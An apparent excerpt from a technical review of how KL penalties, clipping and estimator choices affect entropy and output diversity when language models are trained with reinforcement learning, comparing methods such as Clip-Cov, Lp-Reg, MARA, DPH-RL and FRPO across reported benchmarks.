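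In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained eleven open models without a KL penalty and measured how fast entropy fell. In the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual gains. Accuracy R and entropy H fitted the curve R = −a·exp(H) + b, which implies that accuracy reaches a ceiling of b − a when entropy reaches zero.

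They traced the fall to a covariance. If an update changes the tokens' scores by Δz, each probability p changes by p times the difference between its Δz and the average Δz. To first order, the entropy therefore changes by

−Cov(log p, Δz)

as *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) also states. With two tokens at 90% and 10%, raising the common token's score by 0.1 lowers entropy by 0.02 nats, and raising the rare token's score by 0.1 adds the same amount. Training raises the scores of tokens with a positive advantage (a better result than average), and these are mostly tokens that were likely already. A similar formula in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that an update to one token leaves the others alone, which holds only roughly in a model with shared parameters.

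A few tokens account for much of the covariance, so Cui and colleagues restrained only those. *Clip-Cov* leaves a small random sample of the high-covariance tokens out of the update. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) took its Clip-Cov settings from the original, and they leave out 2 in every 10,000 tokens. *KL-Cov* applies a KL penalty to the tokens with the highest covariance.

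verl's *Recipe* (2025), the documentation for their code, gives averages over seven math benchmarks. On Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO scored 38.6%, Clip-Cov 40.4% and KL-Cov 40.6%. On the 32-billion-parameter version, the scores were 45.8%, 50.3% and 52.2%. These averages differ from the simple means of the listed scores by up to 1.3 points, and by the simple means Clip-Cov leads on the smaller model.

Later results with Clip-Cov are mixed. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an agent's training run in which Clip-Cov kept entropy between about 0.73 and 0.64 after other remedies had failed. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), the MATH500 score of a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000, as its answers ran to the length limit. By then nearly every attempt failed, so the model had little to learn from.

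### Is high entropy worth having?

The curve fitted by Cui and colleagues suggests that a model gains accuracy by losing entropy. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, found that accuracy can rise without that loss. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an adaptive entropy bonus, which switches on when entropy falls below its starting value and grows until entropy recovers. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition exam, kept rising while entropy stayed near its starting value, and ended higher than in the run without the bonus.

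A bonus with a fixed coefficient is harder to tune, because a small coefficient has no effect and a large one makes entropy rise sharply. But Jin and colleagues found that fixed coefficients of 0.001 and 0.002 reduced the overconfidence that GRPO caused.

Changing the clipping can also maintain entropy without a bonus. GRPO, like PPO, ignores an update once a token's probability has moved too far from its value when the batch was sampled. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that removing the upper limit raised entropy and removing the lower limit reduced it. Jin and colleagues prevented the collapse by raising the upper limit from 20% to 28%, which lets the probabilities of rare tokens increase more.

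More entropy doesn't reliably mean more accuracy. Across Jin and colleagues' runs, the rank correlation between entropy and average accuracy was 0.42 on AIME 2024 but −0.89 on LiveCodeBench, a coding test. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, a method called GTPO drove entropy almost to zero early on and still scored 71.0% on MATH500 with a 7-billion-parameter model.

### Protecting plausible rare tokens

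*Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that exploration depends on which rare tokens the model keeps producing. GRPO gradually suppressed words that open a new line of reasoning, such as "wait" and "perhaps", while an entropy bonus made irrelevant words such as "cost" more likely. Among tokens with probabilities below 10%, the useful words consistently had a higher average probability than the irrelevant ones, so a probability threshold can partly separate them.

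Lp-Reg discards every token less than 2% as likely as the top one and rescales the rest into a proxy distribution. It then penalizes KL(π_proxy‖π), the forward KL from the proxy to the policy. The penalty applies only where the sampled token was among the least likely 0.5% or 1% in the batch, was kept in the proxy, and had a negative advantage.

The table gives average accuracy on five math benchmarks, using each run's best score. "Reused" means eight updates per batch of samples, and "fresh" means the current policy generated the samples.

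| Method | 32B, reused | 14B, reused | 32B, fresh | 14B, fresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 47.3% | 51.1% | 48.6% | 57.4% |
| GRPO plus entropy bonus | – | – | 23.3% | 50.4% |
| Higher upper clip | 51.5% | 56.2% | – | – |
| KL-Cov | 50.0% | 57.3% | – | – |
| Updates on high-entropy tokens only | 51.5% | 55.9% | 50.7% | 57.5% |
| Lp-Reg | 50.6% | 57.1% | 52.5% | 60.2% |

Lp-Reg led only with fresh samples, a setting in which KL-Cov was not tested. It also stayed stable for 3,000 steps on the 32B model, which is Qwen2.5 (the 14B model is Qwen3). The entropy bonus did badly, but it was tested at only one coefficient, 0.002, which caused no such collapse in Jin and colleagues' smaller model.

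The mechanism may differ from the one Guanhua Huang and colleagues describe. With fresh samples, the proxy is a trimmed copy of the current policy, so the penalty equals −log S, where S is the total probability of the tokens that pass the filter. Minimizing the penalty pushes the discarded tokens down and the others up in proportion to their current probabilities. "Wait" at 6% gets a fifteenth of the upward push that a token at 90% gets, and none once it falls below the threshold. The penalty may therefore help mostly by making nonsense tokens less likely, whereas an entropy bonus makes them more likely.

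## Which penalties keep outputs diverse?

A set of outputs can vary in wording, meaning or method, and researchers measure each differently. For wording, *distinct n-grams* is the number of different short word sequences divided by the total number, across several outputs for the same prompt. For meaning, a second model turns each output into a vector, and the score is 1 minus the average similarity between vectors. To count methods, researchers usually have another language model group the solutions by method. Pass@k measures only whether at least one of k attempts succeeds.

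Sixteen proofs by induction in different words would score high on distinct n-grams and lower on semantic spread, and would count as one strategy. Pass@k is an even less direct measure of diversity. Suppose one model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, while another solves each problem half the time. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but their pass@8 scores are 50% and 99.6%. A model that solves every problem by the same method also has a perfect pass@k. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) notes that token entropy can stay high while a model's final solutions become few. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, a 2024 workshop paper, found that supervised and reward-based tuning affect token-level and output-level diversity differently.

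Early evidence that RLHF narrows outputs comes from *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta et al., 2023). The researchers tuned the original LLaMA 7B to summarize Reddit posts, using PPO with a reverse KL penalty at β = 0.05, and sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. Summaries of the same post varied much less than the supervised model's, both in n-grams and semantic spread. A third measure, based on how often sentences contradict or imply one another, showed no meaningful difference. The gap between the two models was also much smaller across summaries of different posts.

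In Kirk and colleagues' runs, raising β lowered both performance and the diversity of summaries for the same post. It should have restored some of the lost variety, since the optimal policy approaches the more varied reference as β grows. The result is hard to explain from the formula for the optimum, so it probably comes from the training process.

### Does reverse KL seek one mode?

The usual explanation for low diversity is the direction of the divergence. Reverse KL averages over the policy's own outputs, so it penalizes the policy only slightly for missing one of the other distribution's peaks, or modes. Forward KL averages over the other distribution, so it penalizes the policy for every peak it misses. If we fit a single bell curve to a distribution with two peaks, minimizing reverse KL places the curve over one peak, while minimizing forward KL spreads it across both.

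*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026) attributes the loss of diversity in reasoning models to the mode-seeking property of reverse KL. *Beyond Mode Collapse*, a 2026 conference paper, gives the same explanation and approximates forward KL instead. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) argues the same about the reverse KL penalty.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. The bell curve covers one peak because it can't represent two. When they gave every option its own adjustable probability, minimizing the KL divergence in either direction recovered both peaks. Language models are also flexible, but the three-token example in an earlier section shows that they can still fail to represent a target.

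The account also describes a divergence that serves as the loss, and a penalty works differently. With a forward KL penalty, training raises the log-probability of each response with weight

π(y) r(y) + β π_ref(y)

With a forward KL penalty, the gradient has two parts. The first pushes towards reward as usual, which favors responses that are already likely, and the second imitates the reference. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that this is not the gradient of a forward KL loss for any fixed target distribution, so a forward KL penalty doesn't automatically have the mass-covering behavior of a forward KL loss.

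### What the optimum looks like in each direction

GX-Chen and colleagues point out that exponential tilting, the optimum under reverse KL, is extreme at common settings. At β = 0.001, if two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, the better one becomes about 10^43 times as likely as the other.

Forward KL also reduces diversity, but less sharply. Suppose the reference model gives two answers a probability of 50% each, and their rewards are 1 and 0.9. The table shows the probability of the worse answer under each penalty, calculated from the formulas for the optimal policy.

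| β | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 26.9% | 29.3% |
| 0.01 | 0.005% | 4.8% |
| 0.001 | practically 0 | 0.5% |

More generally, if the best answer's reward exceeds the next highest by ΔR, the other answers have a combined probability of less than β/ΔR under forward KL. This follows from the formula β π_ref/(λ − r), because λ always exceeds the highest reward. Forward KL therefore can't prevent concentration once the gap is large compared with β. *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Qiyuan Huang and colleagues, October 2026) proves the same conclusion for KL and Jensen-Shannon penalties on whole strategies.

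Forward KL does better in the table partly because it is the stronger penalty there. Reverse KL would also give the worse answer a probability of 4.8% at β = 0.033. With only two answers, either penalty can produce any policy the other can, at a different β. With more answers, the policies differ in shape, as in the three-answer example earlier.

β also decides which answer wins when the better one is rarer. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, the reference gives 1.7% to an answer with reward 0.75 and 0.26% to one with reward 1. Setting the two optimal probabilities equal gives β = 0.25/log(1.7/0.26), or about 0.13. Above that value the common answer is more likely, and below it the rare one is. Their trained policies switched between 0.15 and 0.10, as predicted.

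The most important case for RLVR is when all correct answers receive the same reward. Reverse KL then keeps the correct answers in the same proportions as in the reference policy, and GX-Chen and colleagues show that forward KL does too. This holds for every f-divergence with an invertible link, because the density ratio between the policy and the reference then depends only on the reward. The divergence and β together determine how often the policy is correct, but they don't affect the relative probabilities of the correct answers.

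If the reference prefers one correct answer to another 15 to 1, the optimum does too. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as collapse by design, but the optimum is no narrower than the reference among correct answers. If a trained model is narrower than the reference on those answers, training must have caused the narrowing.

### How training narrows the policy further

Lochab and colleagues studied this with no penalty at all (β = 0). The objective is then the total probability of correct answers, so a policy that always gives the same correct answer scores exactly as well as one that gives all of them equally often. Sampling decides between them. With K samples per prompt, the log of the ratio between two correct answers changes on average by

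η A K (π₁ − π₂)

per update, where η is the learning rate and A is the advantage that correct answers share. The more common answer pulls further ahead, and the gap then grows faster. In a small simulation, GRPO started from equal probabilities and still collapsed, onto whichever correct answer happened to come up more often early on.

An answer can become too rare to recover. If each batch has 16 samples, an answer with a 1% probability appears in 15% of batches, and one with a 0.1% probability appears in 1.6%. When an answer doesn't appear, its probability tends to fall further as training raises the probabilities of other answers.

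The direction of the KL penalty affects how strongly training restores a rare answer. Suppose the reference gives two correct answers probabilities of 90% and 10%, and training has moved them to 99.9% and 0.1%. If each answer has its own adjustable score, a reverse KL penalty raises the rare answer's score with an average strength of 0.0047β, and a forward KL penalty with 0.099β, 21 times as much. Reverse KL averages over the policy's outputs, so its push shrinks as the policy produces the answer less often. Forward KL averages over reference samples, so its push instead approaches β times the answer's reference probability. Comparing only the two optima would miss this advantage during training, which depends on having reference samples to train on.

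### Changing the reward instead

If equal rewards preserve the reference's imbalance, developers can make the rewards unequal on purpose. GX-Chen and colleagues call their version *mode anchored reward augmentation* (MARA). It takes the answers in a batch that score above a threshold and picks the one most likely under the reference, z, as an anchor. Every other good answer y then gets the reward

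r(z) + β log[π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)]

Under reverse KL, the bonus exactly cancels the differences in the reference policy's probabilities for good answers, so the optimal policy gives them all the same probability. With β = 0.01, an answer that is 15 times less likely than the anchor under the reference policy requires a bonus of only 0.027.

In the first MARA experiment, Qwen2.5-3B was trained to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one run ended up producing a single number, usually 1, which the base model favored. Many of the MARA runs learned to produce both about equally often. MARA also improved the trade-off between reward and entropy, with either a forward or a reverse KL penalty. The optimum under the ordinary penalty would still favor 1 but would not eliminate 2, so the collapse to a single number looks like the sampling effect that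 Lochab and colleagues describe.

The second test used Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended chat requests with a learned reward. A different reward model scored the answers to the test prompts. MARA builds on RLOO, a policy-gradient method.

| Model | Test reward | Distinct n-grams | Semantic spread | Functionally distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
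| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

In this table, all four kinds of training made the wording more varied than the starting model's but the meaning less varied. The number of distinct answers, in the last column, has a standard error of about 0.25, so only MARA with forward KL may have raised it. In a separate test on drug design, MARA found 4% to 12% more unique high-scoring molecules than the standard method, with similar diversity of chemical structure.

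MARA is risky when the reward has errors. Any answer above the threshold gets the same target probability as the anchor, however unlikely it was under the reference. If the reward model wrongly scores a rare answer above the threshold, the answer's low reference probability, which was all that kept it rare, no longer does so. The bonus can also grow large for long texts. If two answers differ by 200 nats under the reference, the rarer one gets a bonus of 2 at β = 0.01, twice the reward for being correct.

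Lochab and colleagues also aim for equal probability among correct answers, but they add a penalty for unevenness to GRPO, which shifts the updates towards underrepresented correct answers. They prove that the uniform policy is the safest choice if some correct answers might later stop working. On three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, they report gains of up to 10 points in pass@64 on AIME 2024, which is three problems on a 30-problem exam, and up to 45% more variety in the equations used. Sinha and colleagues, who divide each reward by how often its outcome occurs, argue that a KL penalty then no longer has to counteract collapse and can serve only its intended purpose of setting how close the policy stays to the reference.

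Qiyuan Huang and colleagues use a forward KL term for a different purpose in their method, Mesh Learning. Another model briefly describes four possible strategies for each training problem, and the policy tries all of them. For each strategy, the method measures how much the log-probability of its correct solutions has grown since the start, turns the four figures into a distribution, and penalizes the forward KL from the uniform distribution to it. The penalty slows a strategy that grows faster than the others but doesn't resist growth that all four share, so it doesn't tie the policy to the reference.

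On Qwen3-4B, Mesh Learning scored 56.7% on AIME 2026, compared with 43.3% for GRPO with or without a reverse KL penalty. Its pass@128 was 32.6 points higher than the baselines'. Adding only the strategy descriptions to GRPO barely improved its results, which suggests that the balancing was responsible for the gains.

### Forward KL and Jensen-Shannon in RLVR

The most direct test of other divergences in RLVR is DPH-RL (diversity-preserving hybrid reinforcement learning), which Li and colleagues introduced in September 2025. It treats easy and hard prompts differently:

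1. Sample eight answers to each training prompt from the starting model.
2. Call a prompt solved if at least six answers are correct (seven for Qwen models), then draw one more answer and keep it only if it is correct.
3. On the unsolved prompts, train with ordinary reinforcement learning and no penalty.
4. On the solved prompts, use no reward and minimize the divergence from the starting model on the stored answers.

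With forward KL, the last step is supervised training on the model's own earlier correct answers. Each stored answer gets the same upward push, regardless of how its probability has changed. With Jensen-Shannon, the push is ½u log[(1 + u)/(2u)], where u is the answer's current probability divided by its probability under the reference model. The push is 0.10 when an answer has lost half its probability, 0.02 when it has lost 99%, and negative when it has become more likely. Neither version needs the reference model in memory during training. Li and colleagues also prove a bound on how much an update improves the reward, but it assumes that the stored answers are at least as good as the current policy's, and it doesn't concern diversity.

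The model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on the Bird dataset to write database queries in SQL. Spider, a second SQL dataset, was used only for testing. The math column shows how SQL training affected an unrelated skill, and averages pass@k on six tests, with k between 8 and 64. "Greedy" means a single answer generated by choosing the most likely token at each step. GRPO and DAPO (a variant with a higher upper clipping limit) had no penalty.

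| Training | Bird, greedy | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, greedy | Spider, pass@16 | Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 42.4% | 75.0% | 71.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
| GRPO | 58.5% | 67.7% | 73.0% | 80.6% | 52.4% |
| DAPO | 60.0% | 69.0% | 71.1% | 76.7% | 52.6% |
| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 71.0% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
| DPH-RL, α = 0.2 | 60.1% | 69.1% | 75.4% | 80.1% | 57.9% |
| DPH-RL, α = 0.8 | 60.5% | 70.4% | 75.8% | 83.6% | 58.8% |
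| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 77.4% | 85.7% | 61.0% |
| DPH-RL, Jensen-Shannon | 62.8% | 72.4% | 76.0% | 84.1% | 60.2% |

Here α near 0 is close to reverse KL and α near 1 is close to forward KL. On Bird, every method improved the single answer but lowered pass@16. At k = 8, forward KL (70.1%), Jensen-Shannon (70.5%) and reverse KL (69.8%) all stayed slightly above the starting model (68.8%). The clear differences were on tasks the models had not trained on, where forward KL and Jensen-Shannon almost entirely preserved the starting model's math scores, while the other baselines lost 8 to 12 points.

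They then trained on math. The figures are average pass@k on seven tests.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.1% | 65.4% |
| GRPO | 51.8% | 67.7% |
| Reverse KL | 49.6% | 68.0% |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 54.4% | 70.4% |
| DPH-RL, Jensen-Shannon | 54.2% | 70.7% |

On Qwen, forward KL's lead over reverse KL comes entirely from the two AIME exams, where it amounts to five problems out of 60. Both average 73.9% on the other five tests. The gap is broader on Llama, where every trained model scored below the starting model.

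### Direction, strength or replayed data?

Li and colleagues credit the direction of the divergence for DPH-RL's diverse outputs, but their reverse KL baseline differs from DPH-RL in other ways too. On prompts the model already solves, DPH-RL stops rewarding it and replays stored correct answers instead. Li and colleagues also gave reverse KL a weight of 0.01, because above 0.02 the model learned less than it did with DAPO. Jensen-Shannon had a weight of 0.2, applied only to the solved prompts.

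Their other runs help separate these causes. Reducing the Jensen-Shannon weight to 0.01 leaves little more than the split between prompts. At that weight, results on Bird were about the same as DAPO's, but on Spider the greedy score was 76.4%, compared with 71.1% for DAPO, and pass@16 was 80.8%, compared with 76.7%. Some of the benefit on Spider therefore seems to come from no longer rewarding the model on easy prompts. This fits a finding by Plyusov and colleagues, cited by Lochab and colleagues, that easy prompts cause the strongest concentration. Strengthening the penalty by raising the weight from 0.01 to 0.2 added 4.3 points of pass@16 on Bird and 3.3 on Spider.

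The replayed data made the largest difference. Li and colleagues kept Jensen-Shannon and varied which prompts it covered:

| Prompts with replayed answers | Bird, greedy | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, greedy | Spider, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 692 (8 of 8 correct) | 61.4% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 87.2% |
| 2,248 (at least 6 of 8) | 62.8% | 72.4% | 76.0% | 84.1% |
| 3,175 (at least 5 of 8) | 60.2% | 74.0% | 74.3% | 88.9% |
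| All 8,958 | 57.4% | 76.6% | 71.8% | 90.3% |

When answers were replayed for every prompt, pass@16 on Bird was higher than the starting model's, but the greedy score was lower than GRPO's. The setup in the first row does well with few prompts partly because it kept all eight answers to each prompt, about 5,500 in total.

The α-family offers the best comparison of KL direction, if its runs all used the same replay, as the general form of the method implies. Moving from the reverse KL baseline to α = 0.2, which is still near reverse KL, raised the math average by 9.4 points, and moving from there to forward KL added 3.1. On Spider, pass@16 hardly differed between the baseline and α = 0.2, but rose by 5.6 points from there to forward KL. Direction therefore seems to contribute something, although giving the penalties equal weights doesn't make them equally strong.

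The reverse KL baseline's result is also strange, because its math average was 3.9 points below that of GRPO, which had no penalty. A penalty for moving away from the starting model shouldn't by itself make the model forget more, and "mode seeking" doesn't explain why it would do worse than no penalty. A problem with that run or its settings is as likely to explain the gap as the direction of the divergence.

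Forward KL's gains in RLVR thus come mainly from replaying correct answers and less from its direction. In preference tuning, its diversity was at least partly due to the penalty's strength, since the f-DPO policies that stayed most varied had also learned least. Jensen-Shannon's gains depend on its weight and on the replayed data, and no evidence yet ties them to the divergence itself. When Qiyuan Huang and colleagues added each penalty to GRPO, Jensen-Shannon averaged 29.1% accuracy over four tests on Qwen2.5-7B, and KL averaged 31.5%. On Qwen3-4B the averages were 52.5% and 52.0%, so neither penalty was consistently better. Reverse KL does preserve some variety on the training task, where it matched forward KL's pass@16 on Bird. Applying reverse KL only to the solved prompts, at a weight tuned for pass@k, would show how much of the remaining difference is due to its direction.

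## Does the penalty in the code match the divergence in the paper?

A divergence between two policies is an average over every response they could produce, so training code has to estimate it from the responses it samples. An estimate can be right on average and still give the wrong gradient. A run described as having a reverse KL penalty may therefore be minimizing forward KL or applying no penalty on average.

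### Three estimators of reverse KL

Here u is the density ratio of a single token, given the text before it. Most code uses one of three estimators that go back to Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, known as k1, k2 and k3:

k1 = log u

k2 = ½(log u)²

k3 = 1/u − 1 + log u

k1 applies the definition of reverse KL to one sample. It is correct on average, but it is negative for any token that has become less likely. k3 adds 1/u − 1, which averages zero over the policy's samples and keeps the total from ever being negative. k2 is never negative either, but its average is close to the KL only when the two policies are close. Suppose the next token can be A, B or C:

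| Token | Policy | Reference | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 40% | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| B | 29% | 40% | −0.32 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| C | 1% | 20% | −3.00 | 4.49 | 16.00 |
| Average over the policy's samples | | | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.27 |

Developers often prefer k3 because it is less noisy than k1 when the policy is close to the reference. Here k3 is noisier (a standard deviation of 1.58, compared with 0.52 for k1) because 60% of its average comes from a token that appears once in 100 samples. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models*, reduce the noise in k1 by averaging over all possible next tokens at each position instead of using only the sampled one.

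### From the value to the gradient

As Go and colleagues showed for divergences from a target distribution, the gradient of an f-divergence is a policy gradient:

∇D = Σ f′(u) ∇π = E[f′(u) ∇log π]

where the average runs over the policy's samples. The right quantity to subtract from the reward is therefore β times the link function, f′(u). The value of the divergence is instead the average of f(u)/u. For reverse KL, these two quantities are log u + 1 and log u, and the constant makes no difference to the gradient. For other divergences they don't match. Under forward KL they are −1/u and −(log u)/u, which for token C come to −20 and 60. Subtracting the first from the reward makes C more likely, as a penalty should, but subtracting the second makes it even rarer.

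Code can subtract an estimator h(u) from the reward or add it to the loss. Subtracting it from the reward treats h(u) as a fixed number, so the gradient is E[h(u) ∇log π]. Adding it to the loss differentiates h(u) but ignores how the parameters affect which tokens the policy samples, so the gradient is E[u h′(u) ∇log π]. By the product rule, the true gradient of the average of h is the sum of the two. Used alone, the reward placement acts like a penalty with link function h(u), and the loss placement acts like one with link function u h′(u).

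The table's last column gives the average push on token C's score at β = 1, assuming each token has its own adjustable score. A positive push moves C back towards the reference.

| Estimator | Placement | Effective link | What training minimizes | Push on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | Reward | log u | Reverse KL | +0.03 |
| k1 | Loss | 1 | Nothing | 0 |
| k2 | Reward | ½(log u)² | Not a divergence | −0.04 |
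| k2 | Loss | log u | Reverse KL | +0.03 |
| k3 | Reward | 1/u − 1 + log u | Reverse KL minus forward KL | −0.16 |
| k3 | Loss | 1 − 1/u | Forward KL | +0.19 |

Putting k3 in the reward pushes training toward a higher forward KL. Whenever the policy samples a token whose probability it has reduced to almost zero, the code subtracts a large penalty from the reward, which makes that token even less likely.

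GRPO's standard penalty adds the k3 estimator to the loss. Its value estimates reverse KL, but its gradient is that of forward KL at each token, with the preceding text sampled from the policy instead of the reference. A study that uses this default as its "reverse KL" baseline therefore compares its method with a kind of forward KL.

### A Comedy of Estimators

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested k1 and k3 in both positions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH problems at four penalty strengths from 0.05 to 1. They used RLOO, which compares each answer's reward with the average of the others.

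With k1 in the loss, Llama became unstable at three of the four strengths, as did some Qwen runs. The term has no effect on average but still adds noise. With k3 in the reward, both models collapsed partly or completely at every strength. Shah and colleagues suggest that high bias and variance caused the collapse, and the sign of the push on token C shows how bias could cause it.

The other two placements were stable. At β = 0.05, k1 in the reward scored higher than k3 in the loss on every test. The table gives the average relative improvement, so an increase from 50% to 55% would count as 10%.

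| Model | Math tests | College physics, chemistry and biology |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.2% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.9% | 3.7% |

In another test on Qwen, Shah and colleagues put each estimator in both the reward and the loss, which gives the correct reverse KL gradient in either case. Both versions performed about as well as k1 in the reward alone and better than k3 in the loss alone. The average gradient therefore seems to matter more than the choice of estimator.

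These results don't establish that reverse KL is the better penalty. The comparisons use the same β for both, although forward KL pushes token C back about six times as hard. Both penalties worked best at the lowest strength tested, and in a separate test on predicting the inputs and outputs of code, training without a penalty did best. With k3 in the loss, the policy stayed closer to the reference, measured by forward KL, and this tighter constraint may partly explain its lower score.

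Large training runs often learn from responses that a slightly older version of the policy generated. When they do, none of the four placements has the correct gradient. According to PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, k3 on such tokens doesn't estimate the value of either KL. Even so, when Shah and colleagues trained Qwen models on samples up to 20 updates old, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss kept training stable, while runs with no penalty became unstable.

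### Should a token pay for what comes after it?

An early token affects all the text that follows, so the gradient of a penalty on whole responses also charges each token for later divergence. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, derive this for a general penalty. If each token costs h(u), token i has the weight

h(u_i) + u_i h′(u_i) + Σ h(u_j)

where the sum runs over the later tokens. A penalty in the loss includes only the middle term. It would not discourage an opening phrase that is ordinary in itself but leads to text far from the reference.

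Putting k1 in the reward includes the later tokens, but in Yao and colleagues' experiments this made all three models collapse. Shah and colleagues' result probably differs because of the algorithm. GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, and RLOO does not. If every answer to a prompt is correct, the rewards differ only by their penalties, and the division cancels β, so the penalty has the same effect however small β is.

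FRPO first computes GRPO's advantages from the original rewards, then subtracts β times the sum of log u from the current token to the end. The experiments use Qwen3 base models trained on about 12,000 math problems with β = 0.01. The figures are simple averages of pass@16 over six math benchmarks.

| Training | 1.7B | 4B | 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no penalty | 49.5% | 59.1% | 64.6% |
| GRPO, penalty in the loss | 50.9% | 68.3% | 61.8% |
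| FRPO | 52.2% | 66.6% | 72.6% |

FRPO has a clear lead only on the largest model. Zhang and Ba argue for the opposite choice, saying that penalizing tokens for later divergence doesn't help when responses are long and rewards are reliable. Their evidence is that WARP, an earlier method with a penalty on whole responses, had 10.6% accuracy on a search task, compared with 31.2% for GRPO. But WARP differs from GRPO in more than its penalty, so the comparison doesn't isolate the penalty's effect.

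### When direction and estimator are entangled

Yao and colleagues also compared forward and reverse KL on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, using k1 and k3 for each. Reverse KL did better, and the gap between the estimators was larger for forward KL. With k3, reverse KL averaged 52.4% across the six benchmarks and forward KL averaged 47.8%, below the 49.5% for no penalty. Yao and colleagues think forward KL keeps entropy higher than is useful for math.

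The estimator could also explain the result. Forward KL is an average over the reference's samples, but training samples from the policy, so each sample needs a weight of 1/u. Yao and colleagues define one forward estimator with this weight. They also define forward k1 as −log u and forward k3 as u − log u − 1, without the weight, and these are correct only for samples from the reference. On the policy's samples, forward k1 averages to minus the reverse KL, so subtracting it as a penalty would reward the policy for leaving the reference. Forward k3 averages to twice the chi-squared divergence minus the reverse KL. If the ablation used the unweighted definitions, it didn't test forward KL.

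Because k3 is never negative, its sum over later tokens always acts as a penalty and pushes the policy in one direction. Yao and colleagues tried to correct this by subtracting a baseline, the average KL per token times the number of tokens remaining, but the average for reverse KL fell from 52.4% to 47.9%. They attribute the drop to a coarse baseline. The baseline is also invalid, because a valid one can't depend on the token the policy is about to choose, and the number of tokens remaining does. Subtracting this baseline gives longer answers a bonus.

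Zhang and Ba used estimators with the correct gradient for each direction and found that forward KL did better than reverse KL. Their basic method is to multiply an estimator by π/π̄, where π̄ is the same probability treated as a constant. This factor always equals 1, but differentiating it restores the part of the gradient that a penalty in the loss would otherwise miss. Multiplying k3 by this factor changes its gradient from that of forward KL to that of reverse KL. For forward KL, they use an estimator whose value is −(log u)/u and whose gradient weight is 1 − 1/u.

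Computing the divergence exactly over the k most likely tokens and sampling one token from the rest reduces the noise. The experiments with this method trained Qwen2.5-3B to answer questions with a search engine. The reference in these runs was a moving average of the policy's own weights, so the penalty did not tie the policy to the original model.

| Penalty | Average accuracy on seven datasets |
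|---|---|
| k3 in the loss | 34.8% |
| Top-k reverse KL | 36.4% |
| Top-k forward KL | 42.3% |
| Top-k reverse KL plus an entropy-like term | 42.5% |
| Top-k forward KL plus the same term | 42.4% |

The first and third rows both have the gradient of forward KL on average, so the direction of the KL can't explain the 7.5-point difference between them. Lower noise probably explains it, although the forward KL run also used half the usual learning rate. The entropy-like term, which moves probability from the top k tokens to the rest, began as an error in the simplest version of the top-k estimator. Restoring it removed reverse KL's disadvantage, which suggests that reverse KL had done worse because it kept too little entropy.

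### Chi-squared over a long response

Another problem with chi-squared is that its gradient weight, u − 1, can have high variance for long responses, because u is the product of all the token ratios in the response. Shah and colleagues warn that a similar ratio, between the current policy and the one that generated the sample, has high variance for long sequences.

Suppose the logarithm of u is roughly normal across responses with a standard deviation of 3.2, as it would be for 1,000-token responses whose per-token log ratios vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. The reverse KL is then 5 nats, and about 40 responses are enough to estimate it to within 10%. Chi-squared depends on the average of u itself, which is about 22,000 and takes about 2.2 million responses to estimate to the same accuracy. Half of that average comes from rare responses that together make up less than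 1 in 1,000 samples. Most batches contain none of these, so their estimate of the penalty is far too low. When one appears, its ratio is at least 3 million, so even at β = 0.01 its penalty exceeds 30,000 and dominates the update. For 100-token responses with the same variation per token, fewer than 200 responses would be enough to estimate the average of u to within 10%.

Clipping u makes training manageable but weakens the penalty on rare responses. With a cap of 100 and β = 0.01, the penalty never exceeds 0.99, even if a response becomes a billion times as likely. The link function is then bounded above, as it is under forward KL, so a large enough reward error can outweigh the penalty. χPO also relies on clipping, applied to the difference between the implied rewards of the two responses in a pair.

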